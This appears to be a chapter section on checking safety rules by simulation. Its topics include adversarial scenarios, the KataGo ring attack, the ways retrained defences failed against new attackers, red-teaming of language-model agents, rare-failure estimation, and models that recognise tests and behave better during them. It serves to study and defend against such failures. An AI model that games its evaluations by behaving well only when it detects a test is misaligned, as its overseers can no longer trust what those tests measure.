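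Designers can instead test the search on a system with a known fault. Before using it on a new reversal rule for TCAS, for example, they could run it on the old software and see whether it finds the vertical chase. If the search misses the chase, finding nothing in the new software is poor evidence of safety. If it finds the chase, it can find faults of that kind but may still miss others.

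## What happens when someone chooses the dangerous scenario on purpose?

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The broadcaster KQED describes two of them running into a street and setting a cone on a car, which flashed its orange lights and stayed put. Staying put is a cautious rule for a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet, and the protesters used that rule to disable the car.

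The group, Safe Street Rebel, complained that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and timed its protest for a state regulator's vote on expanding the service. Its public instructions, quoted in Fortune, were to find a cone and place it gently on the bonnet of an empty car. According to the news site Mission Local, one group of protesters stopped a Waymo and a Cruise car within 45 minutes. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the cars stayed stuck until a technician reset them, and that the protest drew millions of views online.

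An adversarial scenario is one that someone creates on purpose to make the system fail, so its frequency in ordinary traffic doesn't show how often it will happen. If a cone landed on a bonnet by accident only once in 100 million trips, designers worried about accidents could reasonably ignore it, but the protesters could put one there whenever they liked. A stopped car would even pass the test if the designers counted only collisions as failures.

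### The average and the worst case

Let d(x) be the probability of scenario *x* in ordinary operation, and F(x, r) the probability that the system fails in that scenario under rule *r*. A Monte Carlo check estimates the average

ordinary risk = Σ d(x) F(x, r).

An adversary who has seen the rule picks the worst scenario in *A*, the set of scenarios that he or she can bring about:

adversarial risk = max F(x, r) over all x in A.

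The second formula does not contain d(x), so a low average puts no limit on the worst case. If the system always fails in one scenario out of 100 million and never fails in the others, the ordinary risk is one in 100 million, but an adversary who can create that scenario can make the system fail every time.

The adversary chooses a scenario to suit the rule after the designers have chosen it. A paired comparison therefore leaves out the adversary's response to a change in the rule. Pedestrians who learn that cars brake early also change their behavior, but they are not trying to do the most harm.

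Adversaries can't change the weather, and they may lack money or skill or be unwilling to risk arrest, so the worst case they can cause may be mild.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares random and deliberate removal of some of a trained player's moves in simple games, many of them variants of a small poker game called Leduc. An adversary who chose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a Leduc game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in one with 5,531 states. Even the larger game is far simpler than street traffic, so these factors can't be applied to cars, but they show that tests with random interference can badly underestimate a deliberate attack.

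### A few hostile users among many ordinary ones

Most users of a system are not trying to break it. If a share *h* of them is hostile, an attack succeeds with probability *a*, and an ordinary user meets a failure with probability p₀, then the overall probability of failure per user is

P = (1 − h) p₀ + h a.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is hostile, attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time, and the ordinary risk is one in 100 million. Then

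P = 0.9999 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.0001 × 0.3 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 3 in 100,000. That is 3,000 times the ordinary risk, and attacks account for 99.97 per cent of it. Ordinary failures would be the larger part only if fewer than one user in 30 million were hostile.

The designers would need 10 billion plain runs to measure the ordinary risk with a relative error of 10 per cent, but only about 230 runs of the attack to measure its success rate equally well. *h* is harder to obtain, because no simulation of the system can supply it. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *h a* to estimate how often users get a language model to break its safety rules, and treats *h* as a setting to vary. In the example, raising *h* from one in a million to one in 1,000 raises the total from about 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 10,000.

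### Repeated attempts and copied attacks

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 97 per cent chance within ten. For one that works 1 per cent of the time, the chance is 63 per cent within 100 attempts and 95 per cent within 300. If every hostile user in the earlier example tries ten times, the total risk rises from 3 to about 10 in 100,000.

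The attempts may not be independent. If an attack always works on one version of the software and never on another, repeating it does not raise the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls attackers who improve through repeated attempts "iterative-adaptive" and those who know how the defence works "defense-adaptive"; an attacker can be both.

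*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested language-model agents that must follow a company's policies. With ordinary simulated users, the better defences kept their advantage over repeated attempts. But a strategic attacker who knew the policies got past even the strongest defence more than 80 per cent of the time within four attempts.

Operators can limit the number of attempts. If they block a user after three, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

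Both *h* and *a* can also rise once people know about a weakness. The cone attack needed no skill, and anyone who saw the video could copy it. Suppose publicity raises the hostile share in the example from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and better instructions raise the success rate from 30 to 90 per cent. The risk is then 9 in 10,000, thirty times what it was, although the software has not changed. Nobody could have predicted this increase from a low failure rate measured before the attack was published.

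Attackers can also choose where failures happen. A Safe Street Rebel post reproduced by KSL TV described two Cruise cars that had stalled at opposite ends of a block, trapping the drivers between them. Cars would rarely break down in those positions by chance, but two people with cones could stop them there on purpose.

### A Go program that almost always won

Attacks on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, show how much worse a system can perform in the worst case than on average. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These attackers played against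 a fixed copy of KataGo. They could query its neural network without limit but could not see its internal weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

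A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

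The attacker played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

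As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary opponents try to win with good moves and have little reason to steer the game towards such a ring. A million ordinary games without a loss of this kind would show, by the rule of three, that such losses happen in fewer than three ordinary games per million. An attacker could still cause one in nearly every game.

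Training the second attacker took a lot of computation, about 14 per cent as much as training KataGo, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the human expert needed no such computation, and other people have since used the method against several top Go programs.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used a small amount of search. After further training against the newer networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits. If the developers had tested the new version only against the old attack, they would have concluded that they had solved the problem.

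Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new attackers against each defence:

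| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift", in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
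| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but none of the three defences withstood attackers trained against it. Their peer-reviewed version, published in April 2025, reports the same result.

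They had expected Go to be a favourable case for defenders because the rules allow few kinds of action, the program is far better than any human, and all its training is against an opponent. Even so, most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the ring, which people can easily teach a beginner to avoid.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reducing the measured probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. They tested the combined network on 24 existing games by the old attacker. The earlier defences had also done well against old attacks, so the result doesn't show how the combined network would perform against a new one.

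Attackers can also target the defence itself. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended a simulated car and a simulated walking robot over eight rounds. By the fifth and sixth rounds, attackers were targeting the new defence. The study ran only one series of rounds for each machine, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

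### Can an opponent's choice have a probability?

Risk analysts had argued about this problem when assessing terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into steps and gives each branch a probability. Some branches depended on chance, while others were the attackers' decisions, such as which pathogen to use, and experts supplied the probabilities for these.

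In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a committee of the US National Research Council (2008) objected that terrorists observe defences and adapt to them. It recommended models in which attackers pursue their own goals, and advised the department not to use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected the faults. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised this common formula, in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability its chance of success and consequence the damage. The three factors are not independent, because attackers prefer targets that are vulnerable and valuable. Cox argued that analysts should model how attackers plan instead of assigning probabilities to their actions directly.

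An invented example with driverless taxis shows what is at stake. In the operator's records, 80 per cent of attackers use cones and 20 per cent put tape over a sensor. Either attack works half the time. A successful cone attack costs 100 minutes of service, and a successful tape attack costs 80. The average loss per attack is

0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 48 minutes.

The engineers can reduce the two success rates by a total of 40 percentage points. If the attackers' habits stay fixed, the best choice is to apply the whole reduction to cones, which then work 10 per cent of the time. The predicted loss falls to 16 minutes. But if all the attackers notice and switch to tape, the loss is 0.5 × 80 = 40 minutes, and the engineers have gained very little.

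In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues defended probabilistic methods, arguing that no single approach was likely to be enough and that event trees remained useful alongside the alternatives. A probability can express the defender's uncertainty about an attacker's decision, even if that decision is not random.

The taxi example supports part of each position. The records describe what attackers did under the old defences, so the engineers were wrong to use those shares for the new ones. They could instead estimate the share of attackers who would use tape once cones became ineffective. If that share is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 = 28 minutes. This is a legitimate use of probability, but the estimate has to come from knowledge of the attackers, and the engineers may have very little.

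### Modelling the opponent

Cox preferred a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. In the taxi example, the engineers would reduce the success rate of cones to about 27 per cent and of tape to about 33 per cent. Either attack then causes an average loss of about 27 minutes, so attackers gain nothing by switching.

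This split is safer than spending everything on cones, but if attackers keep their old habits, the split loses 27 minutes instead of 16. It is the better choice only if more than about 56 per cent of attackers would use tape after the change, so a rough estimate of their behaviour can be enough to choose between the two.

To build such a model, designers need to know which attacks are possible, what the attackers want and how much they know about the defences. Designers can easily get the attackers' goals wrong. A protester who wants publicity may keep using cones, even if tape would delay the company's cars for longer, because a car with a cone on its bonnet makes a better picture. Sampling helps with another part of the model, the success rate for each pair of attack and defence, which designers can estimate by running many simulations, as in any other Monte Carlo check.

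Go has far too many strategies to list, so the players have to be trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest training new strategies against a growing collection of old ones, or looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium method has been used to master the board game Stratego, which has many more possible games than Go. Tseng and colleagues did not test these methods on the ring attack.

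### Limiting the worst that can happen

A worst-case bound needs less information, because the designers have to know what attackers can do, but not what they want or how likely they are to attack. Suppose that at most ten people are attacking the taxis, each can stop one car every five minutes, and a crew frees every stopped car within ten minutes. Then at most about 20 cars are stuck at any time, whichever cars the attackers choose.

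The bound holds only if the list of abilities doesn't understate what attackers can do. If a video brings out 100 people instead of ten, the bound rises to 200 cars, and if they also find a way to delay the crews, it rises further. A bound can also be so pessimistic that no useful system would pass. Sampling the parts that still depend on chance can make it more realistic. For example, the designers can hold the worst attack fixed and draw the crews' travel times at random to estimate how often a car would wait ten minutes.

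Developers should also sample ordinary traffic again after adding a defence. Suppose they let a car drive on if the object on its bonnet is a cone. The exception depends on the car telling a cone from, say, a person in an orange jacket leaning on the bonnet. A mistake there could injure someone even without an attacker, whereas the old rule only left the car standing. An ordinary paired comparison of the two rules can estimate how much the defence reduces safety.

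### Attacking the system before others do

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. It can work without a probability for each attack or a complete list of attacks, but it needs at least the knowledge, access and time that real attackers will have. *PIPETTE* assumes an attacker who knows the defence and can attack it repeatedly, which is a sensible starting point because a secret defence may not stay secret. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* warns that generic attacks can create a false sense of safety.

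A red team's success sets a lower bound on what the best attacker can do, but its failure sets no upper bound, because a team with more time or a better idea might succeed. After a failure, the system's owner can still report how much effort the red team spent. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly in this way, by the computation needed to train a winning attacker.

Sampling is useful once the team has found an attack. Engineers can repeat the attack with random changes in the street, the light and the position of the cone to estimate its success rate *a*. They can then put *a* into the mixture formula with a range of values for *h*. When a rule changes, the red team should attack the old and new rules separately, with the same budget for each, and the designers should compare the best attack found against each. If the team used only attacks developed against the old rule, the new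 one would look safer than it is, just as the retrained KataGo looked secure against the old ring attack.

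## Does the check work for rules given to language-model agents?

The check works for language-model agents if failures are common enough to appear in the test runs and the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. Methods exist for much rarer failures, but researchers have verified them mostly on small models and simple outputs. Some recent models can also detect when they are being tested, and more runs do not correct for any resulting change in behaviour.

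### A rule about deleting files

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment service. Suppose a company's agent has to ask the user before deleting any file, and users complain about the constant questions. The designers propose an exception that lets the agent delete files in temporary folders without asking.

For a language-model agent, a scenario consists of the user's request, the agent's other instructions, the files on the computer, the tools' outputs, and the random draws by which the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The scenario distribution gives the probability of each task and each arrangement of files. The agent could fail by deleting, without asking, a file that the user wanted to keep.

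A collision-avoidance computer executes its rule exactly, but a language model reads its rule as text and may not follow it. The designers therefore have to separate failures caused by the rule from failures to follow it. Suppose that in 100,000 tasks the agent deletes wanted files in 3 under the old rule and in 21 under the exception for temporary folders. In 12 of the 21, the agent followed the exception and deleted a wanted file from a temporary folder, perhaps because someone had saved the only copy of a report there. The exception itself caused those failures. In the other nine, the agent deleted a file elsewhere, for example because it treated a folder called "old drafts" as temporary. The designers could prevent those nine with an ordinary program that blocks unconfirmed deletions outside listed folders.

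Testing both rules on the same tasks still helps, but giving both runs the same seed does little to keep them alike. The rules are worded differently, so the probabilities for the agent's first token differ, and one different word can lead to a different series of actions. The designers can instead run each task many times under each rule and compare the failure rates.

### Open-ended text and fallible judges

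Physics limits where an aircraft can be a second from now, but nothing comparable limits what a user may write or a file may contain. The agent's own output is almost as unrestricted. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

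Failures are also harder to recognise. A program can check whether a file has been deleted, but deciding whether the user would have wanted to keep it takes judgement. Nobody can read a million runs, so developers often give this job to a second language model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that one could define "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes".

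For rare failures, a judge's mistakes can outnumber the failures themselves. Let *p* be the true failure probability, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The share of runs flagged is then

s p + f (1 − p).

Suppose the agent fails in one in 100,000 runs (*p*), and the judge flags 80 per cent of failures (*s*) and one in 1,000 harmless runs (*f*). A million runs contain about 10 failures, of which the judge flags 8, along with about 1,000 harmless runs. The share of runs flagged is therefore about a hundred times the true failure rate. People can review the thousand or so flagged runs and remove the false alarms, but the two missed failures remain among the other 999,000. The designers can estimate *s* by giving the judge runs with known failures, provided those failures resemble the ones the agent produces.

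### The probability of one rare token

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied a much simpler problem. They estimated how often a model given random input would choose one particular token as the most likely next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as Python code or Spanish text, drawing each input token independently. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain Monte Carlo to find most of these tokens even once.

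Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that led to the target token and weighting the results. The others relied on activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the rare output. It studies the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. The better version splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, *a* and *b*, and combines every *a* with every *b*. From *n* runs, it gets *n*² combinations, and the estimate is

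p̂ = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ yields the target token) / n².

In this way, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. But the reference values were uncertain for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton took them from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token turns up about four times, so its reference value has a relative error of nearly 50 per cent. They also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference values, partly because many estimates were zero.

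Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those known probabilities in practice. They propose a score that can handle estimates of zero and a new method that applies splitting to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the older extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A designer who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a danger might therefore prefer the older method.

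Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their problem is unrealistic. A developer worried about a single token could filter it out, but the behaviours that matter probably involve long texts or actions in the outside world.

### Training a copy that fails more often

Yang and colleagues study a setting closer to that of an agent. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling of the model's outputs leads to a given event. For the deletion rule, this would mean estimating how often an agent given the same task repeatedly would delete a file without asking.

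Their method, iterative unalignment, is a form of importance sampling. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then generates texts from the copy. It weights each text containing the event by the text's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, calculated as a product of the ratios for each token. Training rewards progress towards the event and penalises departure from the original model. Without the penalty, the copy might learn one unusual route to the event and neglect the common ones. The method adjusts the penalty's strength as the weights become more or less uneven.

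Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was the appearance of a chosen token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. In others, three chosen words had to appear, or a simple classifier had to rate the text as profane. The table shows how many texts from GPT-2 Small put an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth in 95 per cent of repetitions:

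| Event | Probability | Plain texts | Texts from the copy | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, text of 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | about 950-fold |
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three words in any order, 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | none (over twice the cost) |

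The first row is an average over ten events. Training a copy for a single-token event took 38,400 texts, so the method is worthwhile only for rare events. Estimates for Gemma-2 were generally less accurate, and Yang and colleagues suspect that its larger vocabulary is the reason.

Yang and colleagues mention the deletion of important data as a motivating example but did not test it. The method would need a score for progress towards such a deletion, and they suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. But an agent can also destroy a file by overwriting it. A copy trained only on delete commands might almost never do that, and the estimate would then leave out those failures. They warn that the penalty cannot recover routes that the score leaves out, and that similar weights across a sample do not prove that the copy has covered every route.

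Long tasks are another obstacle, as long simulations were for vehicles, because an agent may produce thousands of tokens in one task and each token adds a factor to the weight. Tool outputs add no factors, because a file system responds to a command the same way whichever model issued it. The designers also need access to the model's parameters, which a company renting a commercial model usually lacks.

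### Forecasting from the worst test cases

A developer may have a thousand test tasks but expect the model to face millions in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk at the larger scale from the most dangerous cases in the small test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers. A query with a 2 per cent probability can look harmless if the developer tries it only once.

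Let Q(n) be the level that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to ψ(n) = −ln(−ln Q(n)) and assume that, for the most dangerous queries, this lies on a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a ψ(n) + b.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line. The logarithm of Q(n) therefore shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one deletion task in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 10 per cent. The base-10 logarithm has halved, from −2 to −1. Halving it twice more gives −0.5 and −0.25, so one task in 10,000 should reach 32 per cent and one in 100,000 should reach 56 per cent. A company with 100,000 tasks should then expect about one task on which the agent would delete files without asking in more than half of runs, although a test that ran 1,000 tasks once each could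 easily show no failure.

Jones and colleagues first forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions were to produce specific harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these larger errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

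A second set of tests is closer to checking rules for agents. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and used them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions. Each question had two answers, one of which was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

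The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They also assume that the ten highest values belong to the tail that determines behavior at the larger scale, and a different sample of test queries could give a different fitted line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so a forecast from a thousand tasks to a billion would go beyond the range they checked. Measuring elicitation probabilities for an agent also takes many runs. Running each of 1,000 tasks a hundred times takes 100,000 runs, and a task with a one in 1,000 chance of failure per run would usually still show no failure.

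### An assumed share of hostile users

*SCARCE* (Wang et al.) uses splitting to estimate the hostile part of the mixture formula, which is the assumed share of hostile users times the success rate of their attacks. It derives the score for splitting from the internal states of a judge model.

The model under attack was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another language model wrote the attacks. The judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, counted an answer as unsafe if it gave that verdict a probability above 80 per cent. The data covered 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, each followed over 20 turns of conversation. Because a high score does not always mean an unsafe answer, Wang and colleagues corrected the result with labelled examples:

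P(unsafe) = P(high score) × P(unsafe | high score) / P(high score | unsafe).

When the hostile share ranged from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28 per cent either way, so the small difference shows agreement with the references but is little evidence that the estimates were close to the true probabilities. On a different style of attack, the error was about 42 per cent, and it fell to 2.9 per cent after the researchers recalculated the correction from new labelled examples. If an attacker used another new method, the designers would again face a large error until they recalculated the correction.

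The attacks succeeded in 5 to 25 per cent of cases, and the overall event was rare only because few users were assumed to be hostile. At those success rates, 300 to 1,900 plain runs of the attack give an estimate with a relative error of 10 per cent, which the designers can then multiply by the share of users they assume are hostile. Splitting would be more useful for testing a model that resists nearly every attack. *SCARCE* also guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that its estimate is at most 20 times the probability being estimated. This limits only overestimates, while a designer worried about safety needs a limit on underestimates.

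### Replaying real conversations

All these methods need a realistic distribution of tasks, which a developer with many users can take from its records. In deployment simulation, the developer takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and has the new model write the replies. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* applies this to the GPT-5 series of reasoning models and tracks 20 categories of unwanted behaviour, including lying about tool use. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removed identifying information first.

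According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, such simulations can be better than conventional tests at finding new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how often each will occur after release. Conventional test sets may be too narrow to cover everything users do, but the paper describes them as still crucial for stress tests and very rare dangers. Sample size is part of the reason, since 100,000 replayed conversations have a 90 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in a million.

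An earlier version of the approach, which OpenAI called production evaluations, dates from December 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source on AI research, the evaluations uncovered "calculator hacking", a misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 caused by a training bug.

Replaying recorded conversations has the same weakness as replaying recorded traffic. The user's next message was a response to the old model, so it may make no sense if the new model replies differently. People may also give a more capable model tasks that they never gave its predecessor. To test the deletion rule, the designers also have to reconstruct the user's folders. If they fill the folders with invented files, they have to guess how often people keep important documents in temporary folders, and the result depends heavily on that guess.

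### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's braking software, a language model may behave better in a simulator if something in the text suggests a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

Longterm Wiki reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, detected that it was in a test 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1. The testing company Apollo Research said this awareness was "so strong" in Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, that it could not assess the model properly. The rates also depend on the test. OpenAI's production evaluations, built from real conversations, had "far lower" rates than its usual pre-release tests.

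Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, p_r its failure probability in those runs and p_u its failure probability in the others. If recognition is equally likely in dangerous and harmless scenarios, the test measures

r p_r + (1 − r) p_u,

while the failure probability in real use is p_u, assuming that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If the model never fails when it recognises a test and does so 58 per cent of the time, the true probability is about 2.4 times the measured one. At 99 per cent, it is a hundred times the measured one. More runs only make the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong value.

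The error can be larger still if the model is more likely to recognise dangerous scenarios as tests. A folder named "temp" that holds the only copy of a company's accounts may look like a trap. If the model recognises 5 per cent of scenarios as tests, but these include every one in which it would otherwise delete something valuable, the measured failure rate is zero. A comparison of two rules is reliable only if recognition affects both equally, and the wording of a new exception could make a scenario look more like a test.

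Researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment that did this by altering a model's internal activity. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested fell from about 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. This suggests that the original result was too favourable, although the alteration may also have disturbed the model in other ways. Counting such remarks may also miss cases in which a model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them.

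Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for a model that behaves well only when it finds signs of a test. Designers would choose an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour on an input drawn from it. That chance could be far below one in a billion, but the estimation methods have so far been checked only down to about one in a billion, and on much simpler behaviour.

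The more practical remedy is to make tests resemble real use, but realistic tools can be dangerous if they are connected to real systems. A Monte Carlo check increases this danger because it repeats the test so many times. If one run in 100,000 does harm outside the test environment, a million runs will cause about ten real incidents, so designers have to verify that the test environment is isolated before they scale up the runs.

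## How should a simulation result enter the decision to deploy a rule?

Designers should decide what result would be good enough before they run the simulation. They should then weigh the result together with the severity of each kind of failure and experience from real use. They also have to choose how quickly to release the rule, since a slow release limits the damage if the simulation was wrong. Regulators of driverless cars now ask for much of this, but the UN rules approved in June 2026 set no numerical limit on failures.

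### What to settle before the runs

A failure probability needs a unit of exposure, such as one approach to a junction. Tesla's rolling-stop function was on 53,822 cars. If each had made 20 such approaches a day, even a rate of one failure per million approaches would have meant about one failure a day.

If the designers compare the new rule with the old one instead of setting an absolute limit, they also need to set a margin, which is the largest increase in failures they would accept. They need it because no finite test can show that two rules are exactly equally safe.

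The last two choices are the confidence required and who bears the burden of proof. In the rolling-stop example, the exception added seven conflicts per 100,000 approaches, with a standard error of about 3.3. If critics have to prove at the usual 5 per cent level that the exception is more dangerous, it is allowed, because the exact test gave a p-value of 0.065. If the designers have to prove with 95 per cent confidence that it adds no more than five conflicts per 100,000 approaches, the same data block it, because the upper confidence limit is about 12.

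The burden of proof also affects how much testing the designers have reason to do. A short test favours the new rule when critics bear the burden, because it will rarely find a significant difference. Designers who bear the burden themselves need a test long enough to rule out a difference as large as the margin. If the exception made no difference overall but changed the outcome in 11 of every 100,000 approaches, they would need about 270,000 approaches for an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

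Demanding more confidence in a new rule is not always safer. When the old rule is causing harm, as the TCAS II reversal rule was, that harm continues during every further year of testing.

### When some failures are much worse than others

Suppose an exception prevents 20 rear-end conflicts and adds two conflicts with cyclists. The number of failures falls by 18. But if the designers consider a conflict with a cyclist 20 times as bad, the exception prevents 20 units of harm and adds 40. They can capture this by giving each kind of failure a cost and calculating the average:

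average cost per run = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … ,

where each *p* is the probability of one kind of failure and each *c* its cost. The costs are value judgements, so the designers should set them before they see which rule the costs favour.

Rare failures with large losses make this average hard to estimate. If one run in 10,000 causes a loss of 100,000 units and the rest cause none, the true mean loss is 10 units per run. A test of 1,000 runs has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of containing no such failure, which gives an estimate of zero. Most of the remaining tests contain one failure and give an estimate of 100 units, so a test of this size can never give an estimate close to 10.

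This can lead designers to choose the wrong rule. Suppose the old rule causes an average of 12 units of harm per run, all from frequent minor failures. The new rule reduces that harm to 5 units but adds the rare failure, which brings its true average to 15. In about nine tests out of ten, the rare failure will not occur, and the new rule will appear to cause 5 units of harm against 12 for the old one.

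A report of a test with no failures is more useful if it includes an upper limit on the failure probability. By the rule of three, if a rare failure does not occur in 1,000 runs, its probability is below about three in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If each failure causes a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss could still be as high as 300 units per run. Lowering that limit to 10 units would take 30,000 runs without a failure. Importance sampling may need fewer runs if the designers know which conditions are likely to cause the failure.

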